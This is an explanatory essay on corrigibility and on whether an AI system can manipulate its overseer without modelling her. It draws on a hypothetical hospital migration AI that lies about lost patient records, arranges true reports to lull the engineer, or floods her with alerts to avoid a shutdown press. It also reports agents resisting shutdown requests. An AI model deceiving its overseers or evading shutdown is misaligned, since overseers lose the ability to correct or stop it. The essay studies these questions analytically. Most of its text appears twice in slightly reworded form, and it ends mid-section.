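# Whether a system can avoid manipulating its overseer without representing the overseer

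## What counts as manipulating an overseer, and what counts as representing one?

In AI safety research, the overseer of an AI system is the person or group entitled to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that leaves this power intact. Much of the research on corrigibility concerns a shutdown button. A system with a goal usually does better by staying on, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, and designers look for goals that remove this reason. The system could prevent a press by disconnecting the wire or by influencing the person who decides whether to press. A designer can make a system indifferent to the button without giving it any model of that person. Preventing manipulation seems to require more, because most definitions of manipulation refer to somebody's mental state. It is unclear whether a system could respect a person's judgement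 without representing it, or whether a system that represents no people could manipulate one. The answers depend partly on how "manipulate" and "represent" are defined.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to move its patient records from an old database to a new one over two months. Every Friday the system writes a progress report to the engineer in charge, who either lets the work continue or presses a button that stops it. The system scores 10 points if the migration finishes and 0 if she stops it. She stops it with probability 0.4 after a plain report, which mentions that some records have gone missing, and with probability 0.1 after a soothing report. The expected score is therefore 6 with the plain report and 9 with the soothing one.

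*Influence* is any causal effect on what the engineer believes, wants or does, intended or not, so the report influences her whatever its wording. The system also has an *incentive to influence* her, because improving her opinion of the project is a means to a higher score. It may or may not act on that incentive. A *side effect* on the overseer is influence that does not serve as a means. For example, the long reports might tire her so that she starts going home early on Fridays, which makes no difference to the button. *Manipulation* is harder to define. As a first approximation, it is influence that bypasses or corrupts her own informed judgement, and a soothing report may or may not do that. If the missing records were test entries that nobody needs, a soothing report might leave her better informed than an alarming one.

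### Tolerating shutdown and not manipulating

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that a corrigible system must do at the least:

1. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the damage.
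4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so that any new agent it builds has to be corrigible too.

Tolerating shutdown and not manipulating are separate items on this list, and a system can do either without the other. The migration system could stop as soon as the engineer presses the button, yet spend every Friday making sure she never presses it. Or it could tell her everything honestly, including that it has locked her out. The button protects her only if she presses it whenever letting the system continue would be worse for her. The researchers Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt call this condition vigilance, and manipulation undermines it.

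Soares and colleagues also give a formal picture of one kind of manipulative action. In their model the system acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the system then acts again. Write *V*(*a*) for the value of a first action *a* by the system's ordinary goal, assuming nobody presses. Compare a default action *a*\* with a manipulative one, *a*⁻, for which

*V*(*a*\*) > *V*(*a*⁻) and P(press after *a*\*) > P(press after *a*⁻).

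The manipulative action does worse by the system's ordinary goal but lowers the chance that the programmers will press the button. Nothing in these two inequalities refers to a mind. Both deceiving the programmers and physically keeping them away from the button can satisfy the inequalities. Soares and colleagues note that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. For example, a system might put extra effort into making a new subagent corrigible, which might convince the programmers that the system is corrigible too and make them less likely to press the button. This would satisfy the inequalities even though the system is being honest.

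Soares and colleagues think it is a bad plan to settle on a better definition and write it into the system's goal as a penalty. A system that still gains by changing its programmers' beliefs has a reason to search for ways of changing them that the definition doesn't cover, and they would rather have a system that never searches. Their objection is a strong one against every definition below if a designer uses it to constrain a system that still has an incentive to manipulate, but it is much weaker against using a definition to decide what to test for.

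### How much of a person a system can represent

The migration system could represent the engineer to varying degrees. At the lowest level, it fills in a template from the database's logs, and no quantity inside it stands for her or for anything she does.

A *signal variable* is a slightly richer representation. It stands for the overseer's output, such as "button pressed", but not for anything behind that output. The agent in Soares and colleagues' model represents the overseer only in this way. It assigns a probability to each observation given each action, and some observations mean that somebody has pressed the button. The programmers enter the model only as the source of those observations. The calculations that gave 6 and 9 require no further representation of the overseer.

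A *state variable for a person* stands for something in her without describing how she reasons. The migration system might track how worried she is with a number that rises by two whenever a report mentions missing records and falls by one each quiet week. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a content recommender of this sort in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). It picks posts based on the user's current state, and those posts then change the user's state before it picks again.

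A *psychological model* predicts a person's behaviour from their beliefs, wants and reasoning. With such a model, the system could work out that the engineer reads only the first page, assumes anything serious would appear there, and dreads another argument with the hospital's board.

The grades are easy to tell apart when somebody has written the model by hand, but in trained neural networks the representation may be learned and implicit. Carroll and colleagues point out that the world models of language models are often not readily accessible, and the same is true of agents that learn from reward without building an explicit model of their surroundings. Inspection sometimes reveals what a network represents. Researchers have found activity in capture-the-flag agents that corresponds to the status of the flag, and have found that language models trained only on transcripts of a board game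 can represent the state of the board. Some evidence suggests that language models also infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, though other researchers dispute this. So even if a designer correctly reports that a system's code has no variable for the overseer, the trained network may still represent the overseer.

A network also need not use the same concepts people do. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that a system's planning might result in influence on a mind without looking like planning to influence one, and that no feasible translation into human concepts exists. An inspector who searched such a system for "the engineer's opinion" would learn little from failing to find it.

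### Causal influence diagrams and the path rule

Incentives are on firmer ground, because one can often read them off a drawing. A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, in which arrows show what affects what and never run in a circle. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use three sorts of node: decisions, utilities (what the decision-maker is trying to maximise), and structure nodes for everything else that matters. In their running example a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. Cut down to three nodes, it looks like this:

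lecture online? → attendance → test results

Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility. Attendance lies on such a path. In the fuller version of the example, students' illness also affects attendance, but no arrow leads from the lecturer's decision to illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control illness.

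The definition behind the rule is a little more exact. There is a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision *d* for which

E[*U* with *X* as it would have been under *d*] ≠ E[*U*].

Here *U* is utility and E its expected value. Everything else stays as the optimal policy has it, and only *X* shifts to the value that *d* would have given it. The hospital case has the same shape as the lecture:

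report → engineer's opinion → score

The system's best choice is the soothing report, which has an expected score of 9. If the report stays the same but the engineer has the opinion she would have formed from the plain one, the expected score falls to 6. The two scores differ, so the system has an incentive to influence her opinion.

Under the rule, no choice of numbers can produce an incentive unless there is a path, and even then only some choices do. If the engineer pressed the button equally often whatever she thought, for example, the system would gain nothing from her good opinion. If a designer could remove the arrow from her opinion to the score, the report would still change what she thinks, but the change would be a side effect.

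"Engineer's opinion" is a node in an analyst's diagram of the world, and the rule does not require the system to represent it. A system that learns by trial and error that soothing reports score better has responded to an incentive that runs through the engineer's opinion, even though it may have no variable for opinions.

The method is limited because, as Carroll and colleagues note, it is often unclear which nodes and arrows fit a given training setup. They also warn against looking only at a system's objective, since language models can pick up manipulative ways of writing by imitating their training text. A model can do this even if no path runs through anyone's opinion.

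### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues arrange notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They use causal influence diagrams for one of these axes. They do not give a final definition, because each axis raises problems.

An *incentive* to change someone is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may fail to act on the incentive because it lacks data, training or capacity, and a system with random settings has a tiny chance of behaving in the most manipulative way imaginable. As the path rule showed, a system can also have an incentive without representing anyone's mind.

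Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious. They also review stricter definitions, including one by Hal Ashton, modelled on criminal law, which requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. These conditions require little representation, since the system only needs a variable for whatever it intends. A variable for the button's signal is enough to intend that nobody presses the button, but to intend that the engineer become complacent, the system needs something that stands for complacency. Researchers have no agreed way of measuring intent, but a definition of manipulation without it would include a system that hit on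 a covert and harmful act once while trying things out.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their view, someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. But it is unclear what the person must be unaware of, which could be the system's decision procedure, its training, or the fact that any system is at work. Covertness is a fact about the person, and a system can benefit from it without tracking it.

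A definition of manipulation that requires harm is hard to apply because it needs a baseline. People change anyway, often for the better, so calling one change harmful and another natural takes a value judgement. A definition that doesn't require harm covers far too much. It would include a tutoring system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, because the system deliberately changes what they believe, even though it would be useless if it didn't.

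### Accounts that put the target's mind in view

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation between humans under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

One much-cited version of the bypassing account treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. It is hard to target a weak point without some idea of where it is, so on this definition a manipulator represents the target's mind, at least in outline. If influence can bypass reasoning without such targeting, the manipulator needs to know less about the target. For example, if subliminal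 advertising worked as people imagine, it would bypass viewers' reasoning whether or not the broadcaster understood how.

Both versions have counterexamples. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, with the buyers fully aware of it, and a subscription that is deliberately exhausting to cancel. Neither tactic is hidden. Conversely, testimony is not manipulation, yet people accept most of it without conscious deliberation.

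The trickery account requires the most of a manipulator. Robert Noggle held in 1996 that manipulative action is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on what matters less, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. The manipulator therefore needs a representation of the target's state of mind and a standard by which that state is faulty. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, another paper by Klenk, stresses that the relevant norms are those the manipulator believes in. Other trickery theorists prefer an objective standard. Charm, nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for the account because they need not involve a trick. In 2025 Noggle offered a wider version, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including acting against one's better judgement under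 pressure.

Some people count pressure itself as manipulation, by which they mean influence that would leave the target worse off for refusing but falls short of force. To apply such pressure, the manipulator needs a rough idea of what the target would mind. Joel Rudinow, in 1978, also required that the pressure play on a supposed weakness of the target.

Marcia Baron requires much less, though she still requires intent. In her view, manipulators need only aim to get people to do what they want and be reckless about the means. Such manipulators have a behaviour in mind but have not bothered about what goes on in the other person's head.

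### Accounts that can do without it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry gives the example of an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps whichever ones raise some targeted behaviour, such as purchases. It may well end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One can keep the requirement of intent and deny that the algorithm manipulates, or drop the requirement. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors take a middle position, on which technologies manipulate in a looser sense of the word. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, that neither can be found in many cases of algorithmic curation, and that manipulation is therefore the wrong diagnosis for them. This may be right about the word, but a system that steers its overseer away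 from the button without meaning to is still a problem for the overseer.

Klenk defines manipulation as influence that aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. An aim here need not be a state of mind, since it can be the function of a means of influence. A recommender is therefore manipulative if it offers the next video to keep people watching and not, even in part, to reveal reasons to them. It needs to represent only a behaviour to bring about, not anyone's mind.

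On Klenk's account, contrary to the usual picture, influencing a person without manipulating her requires some understanding of her. To select a report because it reveals the reasons that bear on the engineer's decision, the system, or whoever designed its template, must have some idea of what those reasons are. Klenk's suggested check is, roughly, to compare what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. He admits that "revealing reasons" needs more work, and that his account might class generative AI as manipulative by nature, which would make the account useless for telling good systems from bad. Purely accidental influence does not count as manipulation, however, so a system with no aim regarding the engineer does not manipulate her.

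*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney, 2024) defines manipulation only by its effects. A statement by an AI system is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney's reasons for focusing on effects are practical. Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions is likely to stay controversial, and a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". Tarsney deliberately uses the person's own standard, so a system that exaggerated the benefits of exercise for the listener's good would still be manipulating.

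On this account, a system can manipulate without representing anything. But reliably avoiding manipulation requires information about what the engineer would endorse if she were well informed. The system that writes the reports need not contain that information. Tarsney intends the semi-ideal conditions to be ones in which experimenters could actually place people, and proposes separate defensive systems that add context to what an AI system has written.

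Legislators have not chosen between purpose and effect either. The European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act would have banned "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour, where significant harm was likely. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) reproduces the amendments.

### Three reports

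Now suppose the migration has lost 400 patient records, and the engineer would stop the work if she knew and had time to think it over. Each of the following three reports leaves her calm.

- *The lie.* The report denies that any records are missing, although the system is busy trying to recover them, because denials keep her from pressing.
- *The true report chosen because it lulls.* Every figure is correct. The first page celebrates the 99.9% of records that have arrived, the losses are in an appendix, and the system selected this arrangement because it makes a press less likely.
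- *The dull report that happens to lull.* A fixed template lists every event in order of date, losses included. It runs to forty pages, and by the fifth week she is skimming.

| Account | The lie | True report chosen because it lulls | Dull report that happens to lull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | yes, if the aim is a false belief | only if the system aims at calm that it represents as unwarranted | no |
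| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | yes | yes | no |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | yes | yes | no, unless the dullness is there to lull |
| Effect on choices (Tarsney) | yes | yes | yes, if the report is what led her astray |

To call the system's statement a lie, one has to distinguish it from an honest error without reading the system's mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) does this with a definition adapted from Ward and colleagues. An algorithm deceives if it causes someone to accept a false proposition as true while it does not itself operate as though the proposition were true. Accepting a proposition here just means acting as though it were true. The recovery work shows that the system was not operating as though its statement were true. If its logs had failed to record the losses, the same statement would have been a mistake.

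That definition also covers true but misleading statements and strategic omissions, so it can cover the report with the appendix. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes. Whether the trickery account counts the report as manipulation depends on what the system represents. If the system has a psychological model and picks the arrangement so that the engineer will feel safer than she should, it is tricking her. If it has only a signal variable and picks the arrangement with the lowest probability of a press, it is not attempting to put her in a faulty state, because it does not represent her states, but she is equally misled. This seems to me a good reason not to rest the safety of an overseer on the trickery account, whatever its merits for human beings.

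## What counts as manipulating an overseer, and what counts as representing one?

In AI safety research, the overseer of an AI system is the person or group entitled to correct it or shut it down. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that leaves this power intact. Much of the research on corrigibility concerns a shutdown button. A system can usually achieve its goal better by staying on, so it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button, and designers look for goals that remove that reason. The system could disconnect the button, or it could manipulate the person who decides whether to press it. A designer can make a system indifferent to the button without giving it any model of that person. Preventing manipulation seems to require more, because most definitions of manipulation refer to what happens in someone's mind. It is unclear whether a system could respect a person's judgement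 without representing it, or whether a system that represents no people could manipulate one. The answers depend partly on what "manipulate" and "represent" mean.

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that moves its patient records from an old database to a new one. Every Friday the system writes a progress report to the engineer in charge, who reads it and either lets the work continue or stops it. The system scores 10 points if the migration finishes and nothing if she stops it. She stops it with probability 0.4 if she reads a plain report, which mentions that some records have gone missing, and with probability 0.1 if she reads a soothing one. The expected score is therefore 6 with the plain report and 9 with the soothing one.

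Any causal effect on what the engineer believes, wants or does counts as *influence*, intended or not, so the report influences her whatever its wording. The system also has an *incentive to influence* her, because improving her opinion of the project would raise its score, though it may not act on that incentive. A *side effect* on the overseer is influence that does not serve as a means to an end. For example, the long reports might tire her so that she starts going home early on Fridays, without this making any difference to the button. *Manipulation* is harder to define. As a first approximation, it is influence that bypasses or corrupts her own informed judgement. A soothing report may or may not do that. If the missing records were test entries that nobody needs, it might leave her better informed than an alarming one.

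### Tolerating shutdown and not manipulating

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that they ask of a corrigible system at the least:

1. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, when they break, or at least tell the programmers about the damage.
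4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new subsystems, so that any new agent it builds has to be corrigible too.

Tolerating shutdown and not manipulating are separate items on this list, and a system can do either without the other. The migration system could stop as soon as the engineer presses the button, yet still spend every Friday making sure that she never presses it. Or it could tell her everything frankly, including that it has locked her out. The button protects her only if she presses it whenever letting the system continue would be worse for her. The researchers Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt call this condition vigilance, and manipulation undermines it.

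Soares and colleagues also give a formal picture of one kind of manipulative action. In their model the system acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the system then acts again. Write *V*(*a*) for the value of a first action *a* by the system's ordinary goal, assuming nobody presses. Compare a default action *a*\* with a manipulative one, *a*⁻, for which

*V*(*a*\*) > *V*(*a*⁻) and P(press after *a*\*) > P(press after *a*⁻).

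The manipulative action serves the system's ordinary goal less well but lowers the chance of a button press. Neither inequality refers to a mind. An action can satisfy both by deceiving the programmers or by physically keeping them away from the button. The paper notes that the condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A system could satisfy the inequalities honestly by putting extra effort into making a new subagent corrigible, since this might convince the programmers that the system is corrigible too and make them less likely to press the button.

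Soares and colleagues think it is a bad plan to settle on a better definition of manipulation and write it into the system's goal as a penalty. A system that still gains by changing its programmers' beliefs has a reason to search for ways of changing them that the definition doesn't cover, and they would rather have a system that never runs that search. Their objection applies to every definition below if a designer uses it to constrain a system that still gains by evading the constraint, but it is much weaker if the designer uses the definition to decide what to test for.

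### How much of a person a system can represent

The migration system could represent the engineer in more or less detail. At the low end, it fills in a template from the database's logs, and no quantity inside it represents her or anything she does.

A *signal variable*, such as "button pressed", is a little further up. It represents the overseer's output but nothing about what produces that output. The agent in the shutdown model of Soares and colleagues represents the overseer only in this way. It assigns a probability to each observation given each action, and some observations mean that somebody has pressed the button. The programmers enter the model only as the source of those observations. The calculations that gave 6 and 9 need no further representation of the overseer.

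A *state variable for a person* represents something about her without explaining how she reasons. The migration system might keep a number for how worried she is, which rises by two whenever a report mentions missing records and falls by one with each quiet week. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a similar content recommender. It picks posts based on the user's current state, and those posts then change the user's state before it picks again.

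A *psychological model* predicts behaviour from beliefs, wants and reasoning. With one, the system could work out that the engineer reads only the first page, assumes anything serious would appear there, and dreads another argument with the hospital's board.

The grades are easy to tell apart when someone has written the model by hand, but in trained neural networks the representation may be learned and implicit. Carroll and colleagues point out that world models are often not readily accessible in language models, or in agents that learn from reward without building an explicit model. Researchers can sometimes detect what a network represents. They have found activity in agents playing capture-the-flag that corresponds to the status of the flag, and have found that language models trained only on transcripts of a board game can represent the state of the board. There is some evidence that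 language models also infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training text, though other researchers dispute it. A trained network may therefore represent its overseer even if its designer wrote no variable for the overseer in the code.

A network also need not use the same concepts as people. Carroll and colleagues raise the possibility that a system's planning could result in influence on a mind without looking like planning for that influence, and that there is no feasible way to translate it into human concepts. An inspector who searched such a system for "the engineer's opinion" and found nothing would have learned little.

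### Causal influence diagrams and the path rule

Incentives are on firmer ground, because one can often read them off a drawing. A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem, in which arrows show what affects what and never run in a circle. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use three sorts of node: decisions, utilities (what the decision-maker is trying to maximise), and structure nodes for everything else that matters. In their running example a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. Cut down to three nodes, it looks like this:

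lecture online? → attendance → test results

Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable *X* if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through *X* to a utility. Attendance lies on such a path. In the fuller version of the example, students' illness also affects attendance. No arrow leads from the lecturer's decision to illness, so the lecturer has no incentive to control illness.

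The definition behind the rule is a little more exact. There is a control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some situation and some alternative decision *d* for which

E[*U* with *X* as it would have been under *d*] ≠ E[*U*].

Here *U* is utility and E its expected value. Everything else stays as the optimal policy has it, and only *X* shifts to the value that *d* would have given it. The hospital case has the same shape as the lecture:

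report → engineer's opinion → score

The system's best choice is the soothing report, which has an expected score of 9. If the system gives that report but the engineer holds the opinion she would have formed from the plain one, the expected score falls to 6. Because the two scores differ, the system has an incentive to influence her opinion.

Under the rule, no choice of numbers can produce an incentive if there is no path. If there is a path, whether there is an incentive depends on the numbers. For example, if the engineer pressed the button equally often whatever she thought, the system would gain nothing from her good opinion. If a designer could remove the arrow from her opinion to the score, the report would still change what she thinks, but only as a side effect.

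"Engineer's opinion" is a node in an analyst's diagram of the world, and the rule does not require the system to represent it. A system that learns by trial and error that soothing reports score better has responded to an incentive that works through the engineer's opinion, even though the system may have no variable for opinions.

Carroll and colleagues note that it is often unclear which nodes and arrows the method should use for a given training setup. They also warn against looking only at a system's objective, since language models can learn manipulative ways of writing by imitating their training text. This can happen without any path through a person's opinion.

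### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues arrange notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't offer a final definition, because each axis has problems.

An *incentive* to change someone is not enough for manipulation, since a system may lack the data, training or capacity to act on it. It is not strictly necessary either, because a system with random settings could, with a minute probability, behave in the most manipulative way imaginable. And as the path rule showed, a system can have such an incentive without representing anyone's mind.

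In this scheme, a system *intends* a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply that the system is conscious. Ashton's definition, one of the stricter versions under review, borrows from criminal law. It requires that the system had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from the result. These conditions require only a little representation, since the system just needs a variable for whatever it intends. A signal variable is enough for it to intend that nobody presses the button, while intending that the engineer become complacent requires something that stands for complacency. Researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but a definition without it would count a system as manipulative for hitting on a covert and harmful act once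 while trying things out.

*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. When a person knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if the person meaningfully assents and coercion if the person does not. The person may be unaware of the system's decision procedure, its training, or even the fact that a system is involved. Covertness depends on what the person knows, and a system can benefit from it without tracking it.

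If the definition of manipulation includes *harm*, it needs a baseline for judging which changes in a person are harmful. That baseline is hard to set because people change anyway, often for the better, and calling one change harmful and another natural takes a value judgement. Leaving harm out makes the definition far too broad. It would then cover a tutoring system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, because the system deliberately changes what they believe, as it must to be useful.

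### Accounts that put the target's mind in view

Philosophers developed most of their accounts of manipulation to explain how humans manipulate each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, last revised March 2026) groups most of these accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

One influential version of the bypassing view treats manipulation as hidden influence. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. It is hard to target a weak point without some idea of where it is, so on this account the manipulator has at least a rough representation of the target's mind. Bypassing someone's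 reasoning without targeting a weak point requires less understanding of them. If subliminal advertising worked as people imagine, it would bypass the viewer's reasoning whether or not the broadcaster understood how.

Both versions have counterexamples. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, mentions two examples of manipulation that is not hidden: an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies while the buyers are fully aware of it, and a subscription that is deliberately exhausting to cancel. Influence can also work without conscious deliberation and not be manipulation, as when people accept testimony at face value, which they do with most testimony.

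The trickery account requires the most of a manipulator. Robert Noggle held in 1996 that manipulative action is the attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, attention if it dwells on what matters less, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. To attempt this, the manipulator must represent the target's state of mind and have a standard by which it is faulty. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, another paper by Klenk, stresses that the norms are those the manipulator believes in, though other proponents of the account prefer an objective standard. Charm, nagging and peer pressure are difficult cases for the account because they need not involve a trick. In 2025 Noggle offered a wider version, in which manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including acting against one's better judgement under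 pressure.

Some people count pressure itself as manipulation, meaning influence that makes refusal unpleasant without quite forcing the target to comply. On this view, the manipulator needs a rough idea of what the target would mind. Joel Rudinow, in 1978, also required that the pressure play on a supposed weakness of the target.

Marcia Baron requires much less, though she still requires intent. In her view, it is enough to aim at getting people to do what one wants and to be reckless about the means. Such a manipulator has a desired behaviour in mind but has not bothered to consider what goes on in the other person's head.

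### Accounts that do not need the target's mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps whichever ones raise some targeted behaviour, such as purchases. It may well end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. We can drop the requirement of intent and say that the algorithm manipulates, or keep the requirement and say that it doesn't. Pepp and co-authors take a middle position, on which technologies manipulate in a looser sense of the word. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, that we cannot identify one in many cases of algorithmic curation, and that manipulation is therefore the wrong diagnosis for them. This may be right about the word, but an overseer would still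 have a problem if a system had steered them away from the button without meaning to.

Klenk keeps the term "manipulation" but redefines it as influence that aims to be effective and is not explained by the aim of revealing reasons to the person. The aim need not be a state of mind, since it can be the function of a means of influence. A recommender is therefore manipulative if it offers the next video to keep people watching and the offer is not even partly meant to reveal reasons to them. It can do this by targeting a behaviour, without representing anyone's mind.

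This reverses the usual view, because influencing the engineer without manipulating her takes some understanding of her. To select a report because it reveals the reasons that bear on her decision, the system, or whoever designed its template, must have some idea of what those reasons are. Klenk suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced if its aim had been to reveal reasons. He admits that "revealing reasons" needs more work, and that the account might class generative AI as inherently manipulative, which would make it useless for telling good systems from bad. Purely accidental influence does not count as manipulation, however, so a system with no aim regarding the engineer does not manipulate her.

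*Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) defines manipulation only by its effects. A statement by an AI system is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have all the relevant information and enough time to think. Tarsney leaves the system's beliefs and intentions out of the definition for practical reasons. Whether AI systems have them is likely to stay controversial, and a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". The standard is deliberately what the person would endorse, so a system that exaggerated the benefits of exercise for the listener's good would still be manipulating.

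On this account, a system can manipulate without representing anything. Reliably avoiding manipulation, however, requires knowledge of what the engineer would endorse if she were well informed, though the system that writes the reports need not be the one that has it. Tarsney intends the semi-ideal conditions to be ones in which experimenters could actually place people, and proposes separate defensive systems that add context to what an AI system has written.

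Legislators have considered both purpose and effect. The European Parliament's June 2023 amendments to the draft AI Act proposed to ban "purposefully manipulative" techniques with "the objective to or the effect of" materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) reproduces the amendments.

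### Three reports

Suppose the migration has lost 400 patient records, and the engineer would stop the work if she knew and had time to think it over. Each of the following three reports would leave her calm.

- *The lie.* The report denies that any records are missing, although the system is busy trying to recover them. The system issues the denial because denials make a press less likely.
- *The true report chosen because it lulls.* Every figure is correct. The first page celebrates the 99.9% of records that have arrived, the losses are in an appendix, and the system selected this arrangement because it makes a press less likely.
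- *The dull report that happens to lull.* A fixed template lists every event in order of date, losses included. It runs to forty pages, and by the fifth week she is skimming.

| Account | The lie | True report chosen because it lulls | Dull report that happens to lull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | yes, if the system aims at a false belief | only if the system aims at calm that it represents as unwarranted | no |
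| Aim plus recklessness (Baron) | yes | yes | no |
| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | yes | yes | no, unless the dullness is there to lull |
| Effect on choices (Tarsney) | yes | yes | yes, if the report is what led her astray |

We need to distinguish the lie from an honest error without reading the system's mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) offers a way to do this, adapting a definition by Ward and colleagues. An algorithm deceives if it causes someone to accept a false proposition as true while not itself operating as though the proposition were true. Accepting a proposition here just means acting as though it were true. The system's recovery work shows that it was not operating as though its statement were true. If its logs had failed to register the losses, the same statement would have been a mistake.

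That definition also covers true but misleading statements and strategic omissions, so it can apply to the report with the appendix. Carroll and colleagues give the parallel example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. Under the trickery account, whether the report counts as manipulation depends on what the system represents. If the system has a psychological model of the engineer and picks the arrangement so that she will feel safer than she should, that is a trick. If it has only a signal variable and picks the arrangement with the lowest probability of a press, it is not attempting to put her in any faulty state, since it has no variable for her states. She is equally misled in both cases, which is a good reason not to rest an overseer's safety on the trickery account, whatever its merits for human beings.

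The accounts disagree about the dull report. It fails Tarsney's test if the engineer would have checked the database herself had she not received it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also leaves out intent. Its conditions for deception are that a signal systematically benefits its sender and causes the receiver to act rationally on a false belief. The template may meet these conditions if forty pages reliably keep the engineer calm and her calm reliably keeps the system running.

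The case would be different if the firm that supplies the system had tried several templates in other hospitals and kept this one because customers who received it stopped fewer migrations. The report would be word for word the same, and the system would still contain no representation of the engineer. But the report's dullness would now serve to reduce the number of migrations that customers stop, and on Klenk's account that makes the report manipulation.

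## How is a system made indifferent to a shutdown button without a model of the person who presses it?

Suppose that one Friday the hospital's migration system can either carry on with its work or flood the engineer with trivial alerts from other machines. If it carries on, she looks over the project and presses the shutdown button with probability 0.5. If it floods her with alerts, she is too busy to look properly, and the probability falls to 0.1. The alerts use up computing time, so a migration that would have been worth 10 points is worth only 9. Shutdown is worth nothing. A system that maximises its expected score compares

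plain action: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

distracting action: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1

and sends the alerts, even though they make its own work worse. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an explanatory article on this problem, points out that a system needs no separate goal of survival to behave like this. Something similar turns up in current language-model agents. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, and among the reasons the agents state for not complying is that the task takes priority.

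An indifference method changes the system's objective so that the alerts no longer gain it anything.

### Why a fixed value for shutdown fails

An obvious fix is to give the system two goals. Its normal goal, *U*_N, is to complete the migration, and this sets the score if nobody presses the button. Its shutdown goal, *U*_S, is to stop safely, and this sets the score if somebody does. The system then has a reason to stop after a press, but before the press it can still compare the two cases and try to bring about the one with the higher score.

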